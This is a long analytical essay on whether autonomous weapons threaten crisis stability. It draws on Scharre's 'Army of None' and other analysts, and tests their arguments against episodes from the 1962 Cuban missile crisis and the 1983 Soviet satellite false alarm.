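# Autonomous weapons and crisis stability: what changes when machines, not commanders, decide to use force

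## What an autonomous weapon decides, and what makes a crisis stable

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. A few have existed for decades. In the 1980s the US Navy deployed an anti-ship missile that could fly over the horizon, search a stretch of sea for the radar signature of a Soviet ship and attack any it found, though no crew ever fired one in combat. Most of the public argument about such weapons concerns the legal and ethical questions of whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and who is responsible for the deaths when it cannot. A smaller group of writers asks whether these weapons make war between states more likely. They worry about crises, which are militarised disputes in which states threaten or show force but have not decided on war. If a machine fires during a crisis, a government may have to answer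 for an attack that none of its members wanted.

Paul Scharre has made this case at length. He served in Iraq and Afghanistan as a US Army Ranger and led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast. He later became a vice president of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His book *Army of None* (2018) has a chapter on crises, "Playing with Fire", which draws on two other analysts. Michael Horowitz had written a monograph on artificial intelligence and crisis stability, and later became responsible for the Pentagon's policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Michael Carl Haas, of ETH Zurich, had warned that autonomous strike systems could cause leaders to lose control of their own operations for a time. In *Autonomous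 Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a scholar of international relations, go further than Scharre and call for a treaty that bans the weapons. Scharre thinks some battlefield uses are acceptable and worries most about escalation.

### What a person can still do

Diplomats have not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US military classifies its weapons by what the operator does, not by how sophisticated the technology is. This classification suits the study of crises, where people mostly want to know who meant to fire.

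Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, compared several weapons for destroying an enemy's air-defence radar, all of which could carry the same sensor and targeting software. The simplest is the American high-speed anti-radiation missile, or HARM, which homes in on a radar's emissions. It stays in the air for about four and a half minutes and can barely search, so a crew has to fire it at a radar whose position they know or can guess. They can ask whether the radar matters and who lives next to it before they fire, but they have no control over the missile afterwards. The HARM is still a semi-autonomous weapon, meaning one that attacks only targets a person has chosen or approved.

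Like the HARM, the Israeli Harpy homes in on radars and destroys itself in the attack. But the Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it detects a target, and it can circle for more than two and a half hours. Its crew needs only a rough idea of where radars might be. They decide that any radar in a certain area is worth destroying for the next few hours, and the Harpy's software selects which one to attack. Once the Harpy is in the air, the crew may be unable to recall it, though they can stop launching more. That makes it a fully autonomous weapon, meaning an autonomous weapon that nobody can supervise or stop while it operates. A HARM cannot be recalled in flight either, but the Harpy's crew launches before anyone has picked a target.

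Scharre then imagined a reusable drone with the same radar seeker and several missiles, able to stay up for eight hours or more. If the drone finds a radar, sends a picture of it and its surroundings to a controller, and waits for approval, it is a semi-autonomous weapon, however far it roams. If it has no link to a controller, strikes one radar after another and flies home, it is fully autonomous. An intermediate design, called a supervised autonomous weapon, would attack on its own while a controller watched and could stop it.

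A supervised weapon is fully autonomous for practical purposes when an engagement moves too fast for its supervisor to intervene. Navies already use supervised weapons against incoming missiles. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, Leys (2018) explains that with the Phalanx, a last-ditch defence on US warships, waiting for a sailor to approve each engagement could mean losing the ship. The same time pressure leaves a sailor little time to halt a mistaken engagement. Scharre compares this to giving an inattentive passenger a steering wheel in a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed, which provides "merely the illusion of control".

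These definitions do not depend on how intelligent the weapon is. The Harpy searches for radio emissions, a fairly simple task. Altmann and Sauer instead call the existing defensive systems "automatic" and reserve "autonomous" for machines that operate for long periods in open, unstructured surroundings and may learn as they go. On that definition, they wrote in 2017 that autonomous weapons were not yet operational, though they grant that many systems fall in a grey area. Scharre's usage seems better for thinking about crises, because a government that has lost a radar will be no calmer if the software that selected it was primitive.

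Some weapons are also hard to classify by the operator's role. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as one formation of tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that a person chose the targets. The article also discusses the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, which can apparently carry out a whole attack by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. The same aircraft can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on how its owner uses it. Altmann and Sauer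 add that the difference may be one checkbox on a screen, and that the two kinds of weapon may look identical from outside. In a crisis, a government may therefore be unable to tell which kind of foreign drone is approaching.

### Moves as messages

In a battle, a commander attacks a radar because it guides missiles at friendly aircraft. In a crisis, both governments are trying to show how far they would escalate without actually escalating that far, and they do much of this by moving forces. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes this as national leaders communicating their intentions through military action. How the other side interprets a shot then matters more than what it destroys. Losing one radar does modest damage, but it may open a gap for bombers, so the government that lost it has to wonder whether bombers are coming.

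Haas thought that the software in autonomous weapons would enter this exchange as "an additional actor participating in the crisis". Its algorithms and mission objectives would tightly constrain it, but it would be beyond its own government's immediate control and could still influence how the opposing leaders think.

A Harpy can't be sent on patrol because it does not come back, so launching one already amounts to a decision to use force. A government could send a reusable radar-hunting drone along a hostile coast while still hoping for peace, and Scharre finds it entirely plausible that governments would, at least during a period of high tension. The drone puts no pilot at risk, reacts quickly, and can defend itself if the enemy jams its communications. If it is also armed and fully autonomous, the government has potentially handed it the decision to start hostilities as well as the choice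 of target.

Crisis stability once had a narrower meaning, tied to the incentives that nuclear forces create. Under the US Office of Technology Assessment's 1985 definition, which Altmann and Sauer quote, a weapon was destabilising if it gave a government reason to attack, especially before it had time to collect reliable information and weigh its options. The economist Thomas Schelling had described how this pressure reinforces itself, with each side tempted to strike first because it suspects the other is tempted too. Scharre's use of the term also includes control over escalation, which should happen only when national leaders deliberately choose it. He quotes the strategist Elbridge Colby, for whom stability means that "major war would only come about because one party truly sought it". In this wider sense, a crisis is stable if it becomes a war only when a national leadership chooses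 war.

Autonomous weapons could increase or reduce the incentive to attack first. A military that depends on satellite links gives its enemy a reason to attack the satellites first. If its weapons can fight without those links, the enemy gains less from a surprise attack, which Scharre counts as a possible benefit for stability. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to have the opposite effect, because they think swarms will be cheap and very hard to defend against, and so will favour whoever attacks first. Both effects are plausible, but there is little evidence for either.

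The problem of control is more distinctive. Escalation is accidental when it results from an act that nobody in authority intended, and inadvertent when those in authority intended the act but did not foresee its effect on the other side. If a government orders its forces to destroy one radar as a warning, and its opponent mistakes this for the start of an air campaign, the escalation is inadvertent. If a drone destroys the radar when the government only wanted it to patrol, the escalation is accidental.

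This can happen even when the drone works as its engineers intended. It may correctly identify an enemy radar that fits its instructions and hit it in a week when its government wanted no attacks. Better sensors and more testing would make the drone less likely to mistake a friendly radar for a hostile one, but they would do little to prevent an accurate attack at the wrong political moment.

### Comparing like with like

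Autonomy tends to arrive with other new features, such as the absence of a crew, low cost and large numbers, and is easily blamed for their effects. Official language adds to the confusion. The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a mission statement built around "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". An unmanned aircraft is not necessarily autonomous, since a pilot on the ground may pick every target.

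Horowitz advised separating what is unique to autonomy from what autonomy merely accentuates, and Scharre turns this into a rule for comparison. An autonomous weapon should be compared with a semi-autonomous one that has similar physical characteristics, including range and payload, and only the remaining difference should be attributed to autonomy. The HARM and the Harpy are a poor pair by this rule, since the Harpy flies more than thirty times as long, but the two versions of the drone are a good one. If both versions began to mistake friendly radars for hostile ones, the controller of the semi-autonomous drone could look at the picture and refuse to fire, or at worst approve one bad shot, see the result and stop. The fully autonomous drone might continue until it ran out of missiles. Since the aircraft, the weapons and the fault are the same, the extra harm comes from the absence of a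 controller. Scharre calls the harm a failing system can do before a person corrects it "damage potential".

The rule also excludes some common complaints that are not specific to autonomy. Altmann and Sauer argue that unmanned weapons lower the political risk of using force, especially for democracies, because they keep soldiers out of danger. This may be true, but it applies equally to a drone with a remote pilot, so it is an argument about unmanned weapons in general.

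Scharre's rule works well for a single drone but less well for weapons that only autonomy makes possible, which may include large swarms. Leys points out that a fleet of unmanned systems all reporting at once may overwhelm both the radio links and the operators. If nobody can build a swarm of thousands in which a person approves each target, the autonomous swarm has no semi-autonomous equivalent to compare it with.

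### The argument in steps

The case that autonomous weapons threaten crisis stability runs roughly as follows:

1. National leaders cannot foresee every situation that their forces will meet in a crisis.
2. An autonomous weapon applies instructions that people gave it in advance.
3. It misses context, meaning the facts outside its sensors and rules that decide whether an attack makes sense, such as the political situation.
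4. Autonomous weapons act fast, and weapons of the same type act alike.
5. People may be unable to stop them in time.
6. So autonomous weapons may use force that no leader wanted.

The claim about foresight is partly psychological. David Danks, then a professor of philosophy and psychology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Scharre that people predict their own wishes reasonably well in situations they have experienced, but much less well in completely novel ones, where they project their present preferences onto their future selves. A weapon's instructions reflect what leaders wanted when they approved them, so the weapon could follow them perfectly and still do something those leaders had since come to regard as madness.

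Armies handle this among people through commander's intent, the stated purpose of an order, which lets subordinates depart from its letter when circumstances change. Scharre's example, in his interview with 80,000 Hours, is an order to use force in self-defence but not to start a war. A soldier may be unsure what that means but will still interpret it. For the radar-hunting drone, somebody has to turn the order into conditions such as a signal, an area and a number of hours. The drone may work well in every test and still fail badly in conditions its designers didn't expect, which engineers call brittleness. Even in the conditions they did expect, a radar signal doesn't show that the two foreign ministers began talking this morning.

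How far newer AI can get around this is an open question. Scharre said in the same interview that AI systems might come to understand the consequences of using force as people do, but that he was "a little bit conservative" on the point. Systems that learn also fit awkwardly with the idea of instructions given in advance. Leys gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go against itself and developed strategies that experts found deeply foreign. He fears that a government could not be certain when its own weapons would fire the first shot.

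Acting alike matters because thousands of copies of one program share its flaws, as Scharre observes, whereas thousands of soldiers along a front are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Speed adds to the danger. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms deployed close together in a severe crisis, each with software that must react to signs of attack within a split second. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame could trigger them. The worst outcome is a flash war, which automated systems start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can follow.

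The conclusion is only that autonomous weapons may use unwanted force. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon could fail less often than a weapon under human control, but he argues that its failures could be much larger, because nobody is there to stop them and every copy may fail at once. To answer the whole argument, a critic would therefore need evidence not only that machines make fewer mistakes, but also about how large those mistakes are and how quickly people can end them.

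The main objection is that most of these premises also hold for people. Human subordinates misread situations and lose touch with headquarters. Leaders have always relied on delegation, which means giving a subordinate authority to use force without asking again, often through standing orders written long before a crisis. If states have lived with this, critics ask what machines add. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which officers on both sides held such orders, is a good case for examining that question.

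## The Cuban missile crisis: delegating force to people and to machines

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, photographed Soviet ballistic missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy responded with a naval blockade, which his government called a quarantine, and prepared to invade the island. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in exchange for an American pledge not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Neither man wanted a war, but in the last days of the crisis their subordinates several times took dangerous actions that neither had chosen. Scharre uses these incidents to argue that machines would make worse subordinates than people. The incidents only partly support his argument, and historians have since corrected some details of them.

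### Two lapses in the American command

At four in the morning on 26 October, a crew at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California launched an unarmed Atlas intercontinental missile in a test scheduled before the crisis. After scheduling it, the air force had put nuclear warheads on nine other missiles at the base and aimed them at the communist bloc, according to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg Became a One Stop Shop for Peace Activists*. The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered the episode in his book *The Limits of Safety*. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), the nuclear policy analyst Michael Krepon quotes Sagan's remark that leaders in Washington were carefully watching the missiles in Cuba while an American one took off without their knowledge.

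Krepon could not say why the base went ahead. The commander may not have seen the connection, or may have wanted to send Moscow a message. Scharre takes the first view, that the officers followed instructions from before the crisis without asking whether they still applied. If so, they behaved much as a machine would have. They could have telephoned Washington, but people do not always ask when they can. The Soviet Union had no early-warning satellites in 1962, so perhaps nobody in Moscow saw the launch.

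General Thomas Power, by contrast, went beyond his instructions. He led Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based nuclear missiles. At 10 a.m. on 24 October, as the blockade began, he moved his forces to DEFCON 2, one step short of nuclear war. Sherwin (2020), in *Gambling with Armageddon*, calls this the only time the United States has reached that level. Power had orders to raise the alert, but without authorisation he also announced it to his troops on an unencrypted radio channel, where Soviet listeners could hear him.

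The alert may even have helped Kennedy. The historian Serhii Plokhy, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dragon Lady Down* (2021), writes that it convinced Khrushchev that an attack on the Soviet Union itself was coming, and so softened his position. But Kennedy should have been the one to decide whether to frighten Khrushchev so openly. Scharre concedes that an autonomous system could not have departed from its orders as Power did.

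### Who shot down the U-2

On 27 October a missile brought down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. In *Army of None*, Scharre writes that Cuban forces appear to have fired it on Fidel Castro's orders, but the Soviet evidence suggests that two Soviet generals ordered the launch.

Plokhy reconstructs the morning from the recollections of Soviet officers, who had spent the night waiting for an American air attack. US Navy jets that could either photograph or bomb had been crossing the island since 23 October, and one general recalled dozens every hour. At about eight in the morning, with rain making an attack less likely, General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, ordered his troops to fire only if the enemy attacked them directly. He had also forbidden them to shoot at American planes without his order. Pliev, who had kidney disease and had not slept, then went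 to rest.

About an hour later the U-2 appeared on Soviet radar. It spent more than an hour over the island photographing missile sites, and regimental commanders pressed the duty officer at air-defence headquarters for permission to shoot. The duty officer telephoned Pliev's bunker, where General Stepan Grechko, the deputy for air defence, could not reach Pliev. Grechko worried that the photographs would be in Washington within hours. When a radar operator said the plane would be gone in five minutes, Grechko decided to shoot it down. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told another deputy, General Leonid Garbuz, who agreed.

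Moscow's messages fit this account. The Soviet defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), reported to Khrushchev that a Soviet anti-aircraft regiment had destroyed the plane to keep the photographs out of American hands. The same day Malinovsky told Pliev that he had been "too hasty", because an agreement to avert an attack on Cuba was emerging.

The case complicates Scharre's argument. A machine that followed Pliev's order exactly would not have fired, because a plane taking photographs was not attacking anyone. But somebody would have had to define an attack for the machine. American commanders hoped that the constant flights would leave the Soviets unable to tell bombers from reconnaissance aircraft when a strike came. If the machine had treated any fast, low approach as an attack, it might have started shooting on 23 October.

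### The retaliation that did not happen

On 23 October, Kennedy approved a contingency plan for the loss of a U-2, according to JFK Library's *Minutes of Meeting of the Executive Committee of the National Security Council* (1962). If hostile action was clearly to blame, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely to have fired. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, could decide in Kennedy's place only if the president was unavailable and the evidence of hostile Cuban action was very clear.

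McNamara later said the advisers had agreed that if they lost the plane "we wouldn't meet, we'd simply attack". The plan in the minutes was less drastic: a strike on one site, with a decision left to the president. McNamara's memory therefore makes the reversal look larger than it was, but there was still a reversal, since they did not strike the site. When news of the loss arrived, Kennedy asked how it fitted with the message Khrushchev had sent the night before, and McNamara replied that he did not know how to interpret it.

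By nine that evening Kennedy had added a condition for attacking the anti-aircraft sites. In JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), he says that the air force should destroy them if anyone fired on American planes the next day and Washington knew by then how talks between the Russians and U Thant, the acting head of the United Nations, had gone. A sensor on an aircraft could detect gunfire but not the progress of those talks. According to Dobrynin's *Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry*, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, told the Soviet ambassador that night that the president was under strong pressure to answer fire with fire, and that doing so would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop.

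Scharre sees the abandoned plan as an example of projection bias, the tendency Danks described to misjudge one's own future preferences. An autonomous weapon would have kept what Danks calls a "snapshot" of the advisers' earlier preferences. On 23 October the advisers had in mind a deliberate Soviet escalation, but when a plane was actually shot down four days later, they thought it might have been an accident.

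The advisers had Khrushchev's message by then, so some of this change came from new information rather than from misjudging what they would want. Designers can add conditions for facts they expect to be relevant, such as whether talks are under way, but they can't easily add one for a leader who discovers, after a pilot has died, that he does not want the retaliation he approved. A weapon programmed with the 23 October plan would have accounted for neither the message nor the change of mind. It would have attacked one missile site and probably killed its Soviet crew.

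### What happened aboard B-59

Also on 27 October, American ships were hunting B-59, one of four Soviet diesel submarines that had sailed for Cuba, each carrying a nuclear-armed torpedo. The ships dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. According to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002), the US Navy did not know about the nuclear torpedo.

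In Scharre's version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo and declared that they would die but would sink the Americans. Firing it normally required the consent of the captain and the political officer. Because Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer, happened to be aboard, it also required his, and he was reportedly the only one opposed. Krepon describes a vote among the three men.

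Arkhipov himself gave a different account in a 1997 talk, his only known public statement on the subject. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington, published the first English translation. He said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, shone searchlights at it and fired more than 300 cannon shells past the boat. Savitsky, blinded, "could not even understand what was happening". Arkhipov said a captain in that state might have instinctively ordered an emergency dive, and once they were under water nobody would have wondered whether the plane had been shooting at the submarine or around it.

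Arkhipov presented this as a hypothetical. He left out his own role and used the word "nuclear" only to refer to a newspaper headline. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, was more direct in a 2012 interview. He said that Savitsky believed war had begun, called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and then got stuck because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

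Ketov was not aboard, and the three members of B-59's crew who back the story did not witness the exchange on the tower. Savitsky had died by the time of the 1997 talk. The commanders' own draft report from December 1962 omits the incident. Savitsky probably came close to preparing the torpedo, and Arkhipov probably helped to stop him. There is less reason to believe that a formal vote took place. In Ketov's version, a blocked stairway gave Arkhipov time to correct a mistaken perception.

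A machine would not necessarily have done worse. The outcome would have depended on how somebody in Moscow had worded an order weeks earlier. According to Scharre, Savitsky had authority to use the torpedo if depth charges made a hole in the hull. They had not, so a machine with exactly that rule would not have fired. If the rule had been to fire when under attack, 300 cannon shells might well have triggered a launch.

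### What comes with a human subordinate

When a leader delegates force to a person, that person can interpret the order. Armies mostly want this flexibility in battle. Scharre quotes Lieutenant Colonel Lawrence Shattuck, who wrote that an enemy with ten possible courses of action has a clear advantage over a commander restricted to one. In a crisis, leaders generally prefer tighter control, since one shot can have political effects. Scharre argues that a machine that never deviates is still not ideal, partly because an opponent can exploit a fixed rule. Haas listed some ways to do this, such as moving important assets next to a hydroelectric dam or disguising an illegitimate target as a legitimate one. The disguise seems especially dangerous in a crisis, because an enemy could use it to provoke an attack that the weapon's owner would then have to explain.

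People can also ask before they act, or refuse. The duty officer spent so long telephoning Pliev's bunker that the U-2 disappeared from the radar screens for a few minutes, and for a while it looked as if nobody would fire. Thomas Schelling thought such delays valuable and recommended "delaying mechanisms, safety devices, double-check and consultation procedures" to prevent unauthorised or hasty firing. Engineers could build a delay into an autonomous weapon, or require a person to approve its attacks. But a weapon that needs approval is semi-autonomous, and it loses some of the speed and independence that made autonomy attractive.

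Fear of the consequences restrained officers in the field less than one might expect in 1962. Grechko knew he would have to answer for the shot and took it anyway. Savitsky, if the crew remembered his words correctly, was ready to die. Fear seems to have restrained leaders more. Khrushchev's aide Oleg Troianovsky recalled that Khrushchev was keenly aware that one spark might cause an explosion.

Finally, people have some idea of how an enemy will react. Kennedy expected that if he moved against Cuba the Soviets would have to respond elsewhere, perhaps in Berlin, and looked for a way to let Khrushchev save face. Scharre credits Arkhipov with similar foresight, saying he understood that a nuclear torpedo would draw a nuclear response. The National Security Archive's material shows him recognising a noisy and frightening display as a signal, but not reasoning about a nuclear response. Recognising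 a signal is a more modest skill, but a subordinate needs it when governments communicate by moving forces.

Some military writers think that commander's intent can guide the use of machines too. Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, applies the American doctrine of mission command to autonomous weapons in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Under this doctrine, a commander explains the purpose of a mission and trusts subordinates to find the means. Michael acknowledges that trust in machines may develop slowly. He cites a survey in which troops who direct air strikes trusted drones less than crewed aircraft and thought them riskier, though those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, describes a related position that the United States and several allies increasingly take.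 In this view, a commander exercises judgement when choosing the categories of target and the limits of the mission, and a weapon that stays within those limits only carries out that decision.

This is a reasonable answer to who is responsible, but it does not help a weapon detect that the purpose of its mission has lapsed. The officers at Vandenberg also acted within their limits.

### The parity objection

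People weakened their leaders' control in all four episodes. A machine would not have broken the radio rule, or come up to the conning tower and panicked. One objection to Scharre, based on this kind of comparison, is that autonomous weapons need only match the soldiers they replace. Kyle Bogosian, who had served in a field artillery unit, made it in *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, an essay for an online effective altruism forum. He was responding to a 2017 appeal by Elon Musk and more than 100 experts for a United Nations ban on such weapons.

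Bogosian argues that soldiers are less reflective than philosophers imagine. They memorise rules of engagement, which he calls an algorithm for deciding when to use deadly force. In an artillery bombardment, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and a gun crew shoots, without any one person deliberating about the whole process. Vandenberg fits this description well. But several people in the artillery procedure could notice something wrong, and Bogosian himself says that the fire direction centre checks for friendly troops and civilian damage. A fully autonomous weapon would search, check and shoot by itself.

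On crises, Bogosian argued that if armies judge machines competent enough to replace people in battlefield decisions, the machines will probably be at least as good as people at avoiding errors. A commenter replied that brittle algorithms might make far fewer small errors and still raise the chance of a very large one. Bogosian answered that the same is true of people, and that no military would want machines that made serious errors much more often. The commenter disagreed, arguing that people have common sense and can think through unfamiliar situations.

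Bogosian's confidence in what armies will adopt is the weakest part of his case. An army can test on a range whether a weapon recognises a radar, but it can't recreate a crisis like that of October 1962. It may therefore buy a weapon that fights very well and learn only in a real crisis that the weapon misinterprets such situations. Danks told Scharre that people estimate the risk of a car accident fairly well because they travel in cars all the time, but that it is "hopelessly optimistic" to expect them to be good at estimating the risks of autonomous weapons.

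Counting errors also leaves out how often each one is repeated. Grechko's decision led to the loss of one aircraft. Malinovsky counted eight other American violations of Cuban airspace that day, and if every battery had run software that shared Grechko's reasoning, several more aircraft might have been shot down. This reply depends on machines sharing the same flaws and on nobody stopping them quickly, so it is much less persuasive against a single supervised weapon.

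The objection is still right that machines should be compared with the alternatives. A commenter under *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, a later post on the same forum, argued that a hard design choice is no reason against building a weapon, and that critics must show why designers would choose worse than the alternatives. That seems fair, because showing that a machine lacks Arkhipov's judgement doesn't show that it would do worse than the usual human officer, who may be closer to Savitsky.

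The commenter who answered Bogosian wanted a human to approve every decision to kill, and thought this would preserve almost all the benefits of autonomy. Bogosian asked whether a person must approve each potentially lethal shot or may give an ordinary fire order, as a commander does to subordinates. He is right that there is no sharp boundary, which is a serious problem for anyone drafting a rule, but some fire orders delegate much more than others. The Soviet battalion commander who shot down Anderson ordered a salvo of three missiles, so one decision already covered several shots. But he was firing at one aircraft, and it was falling after the second missile. An order to attack any radar in an area for the next eight hours covers many more targets and leaves nobody a natural moment to reconsider.

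Bogosian grants that machines react faster and could speed up an outbreak of violence. But he expects a compensating benefit, because a clash without soldiers would carry "less political sting" and a country can accept money for lost equipment. That might have been true of a U-2 without a pilot, but it does not apply when an autonomous weapon kills people on the other side, as a machine that shot down Anderson would have done. Governments may also be more willing to risk a clash if they expect it to carry less political sting. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that replacing soldiers makes offensive war politically easier.

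Bogosian has tried to work out how these effects balance. Assuming that civilians make up half of a war's casualties, he calculated that robots would increase total casualties only if governments saw the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of a war's total cost. He thinks total casualties could rise or fall. The calculation concerns how often states fight and how many people die, and it applies equally to remotely piloted vehicles, so it has little bearing on autonomy in a crisis.

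### Records and responsibility

Machines might at least leave better evidence of how a decision was made. Filler points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas an AI system can log the information it processed and the options it rejected. Such a log could help hold a commander to account. The B-59 incident shows how opaque human decisions can be, since the submarine's officers kept it quiet for decades and historians still depend on the memories of men who mostly did not see it.

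Filler also warns that people and institutions must still answer for a decision, even when it can be traced. In a crisis, timing is a further problem. On 27 October Kennedy needed to know within hours whether Moscow had ordered the shot. A perfect log in a Soviet bunker would have helped him only if Khrushchev had shared it and Kennedy had believed it was genuine.

Delegation becomes more serious when the subordinate can in effect begin a war. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, draw on the legal scholar Ashley Deeks and her colleagues to describe "automated self-defense". For example, a state might authorize a system to respond to a cyberattack, or two navies' autonomous underwater vehicles might react to each other and escalate. The machine's response could amount to a decision to go to war, even though nobody had explicitly delegated that decision. Erskine and Miller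 distinguish this from software that advises leaders, who still make the final choice.

Kennedy's conditional authority to McNamara is a rough human equivalent. Had Kennedy been out of reach on 27 October, McNamara would have had a strong case that both conditions were met. He could still have hesitated because he did not know what the shot meant, but that uncertainty would not have stopped a machine programmed to act on the same two conditions.

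### A blockade that cannot back down

Rigidity can be useful in a contest of nerve. Strategists often compare crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, imagined a driver who wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver can see that only he can now prevent the crash.

Horowitz asked whether autonomous weapons could do the same for a government. Scharre recounts Horowitz's thought experiment, in which Kennedy enforces the blockade with robotic ships programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crosses the line. Khrushchev might gamble that Kennedy would lose his nerve at the last moment in an ordinary blockade. But if Khrushchev believed the robotic ships would fire automatically, Kennedy's nerve would no longer matter, and the Soviets would have to turn back to avoid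 a fight.

Kennedy would have trouble convincing Khrushchev that he had programmed the ships this way, because he would announce the same thing if he were bluffing. The United States would not let Soviet engineers inspect its warships' code, and even an inspection would prove little if the Americans could install different software the next day. Scharre compares this to ripping out the steering wheel and being unable to throw it out of the window. The Soviets would have the same difficulty if they programmed their ships to run the blockade without turning back. If both governments made such commitments and neither believed the other, their ships would fight even though each side had meant only to deter. Similarly, in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a Soviet doomsday machine cannot deter anyone because the Soviets have kept it secret. The Soviet Union later built a partly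 automatic system for nuclear retaliation, called Perimeter.

Kennedy would also have given up the ability to adjust the blockade. According to the JFK Library minutes of 23 October, McNamara said the blockade would not cover petroleum products at first, and that the government should keep re-examining this choice. Software could include an exception for tankers, but if Washington could revise the program day to day, Moscow would have less reason to think the ships were beyond Kennedy's control.

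Scharre describes another way to deter an opponent, the "mad robot theory", which doesn't require proving what the software contains. A government sends unpredictable weapons into a crisis and tells its opponent that it can't fully control what happens next. An untested weapon would work better than a reliable one, because its owner could honestly say that nobody knew how it would behave. The theory draws on Richard Nixon's idea that an enemy will be careful around a leader who seems irrational enough to use nuclear weapons, and on what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance".

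How autonomous weapons affect a crisis depends on how dangerous leaders believe they are. Leaders who overestimate the danger will be careful, and the weapons may do little harm, but those who underestimate it will take risks around machines that are unpredictable. Danks expects people to misjudge the danger, partly because they are poor at predicting systems in which each action provokes another and may think of an autonomous weapon as just "a bigger gun".

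The U-2 incident gives the theory some support. Plokhy argues that the shootdown became a key factor in Khrushchev's decision to accept Kennedy's offer, because it showed him that he was losing control of his troops, and that it drove Kennedy to try harder for a peaceful settlement. Subordinates whom nobody fully controlled made both leaders more cautious, but only after a man had died, and the leaders then had time to act on their fear. Kennedy put off retaliation overnight, and Khrushchev had his defence minister rebuke Pliev by telegram. Leaders who had sent out fully autonomous weapons might be just as frightened, but they could not recall them, and the weapons would keep attacking whatever matched their instructions even after the other side had decided to back down.

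## The Soviet false alarm of 1983: judging a warning by its context

The officers of 1962 had to interpret what they saw for themselves, whether it was a spy plane on a radar screen or searchlights over a conning tower. By 1983 a Soviet computer was doing some of this work. It processed satellite data and raised an alarm when it detected American missile launches, but it controlled no weapons. On 26 September it reported an attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had much the same data as the computer but did not believe the report, largely because he knew things about the world that were not in the data.

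The evidence for what happened is thin. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russian nuclear forces, notes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are virtually nonexistent. He relies instead on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. The incident stayed secret until the early 1990s, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. Petrov's reasoning that night is known only from what he told journalists years later.

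### What the satellites reported

Tensions were high that autumn. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The United States was preparing to put new missiles in Europe, and NATO was planning a military exercise that Soviet leaders feared was cover for an invasion (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*).

The satellite system, Oko, had formally entered service only the previous December. Its satellites took turns watching the American missile fields for the infrared glow of rocket exhaust. Ground radars could give Soviet leaders at most about 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and the satellites might extend this to 30. The designers knew that sunlight reflected from clouds could cause false alarms, so they had the satellites view the missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the earth. Reflected light would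 then pass through more of the atmosphere, and a climbing missile would stand out against black space.

Shortly after midnight, an alarm went off in Petrov's bunker south of Moscow. The computer reported one launch, then four more, and as the count rose, the warning level rose to "missile attack". The system automatically sent the alarm to the command centre of the early-warning army, and Podvig thinks it continued up to the General Staff, the top of the Soviet military. Petrov therefore could not have kept the alarm to himself. His centre's task was to validate it, and RFE/RL reports that his orders were to pass the warning on.

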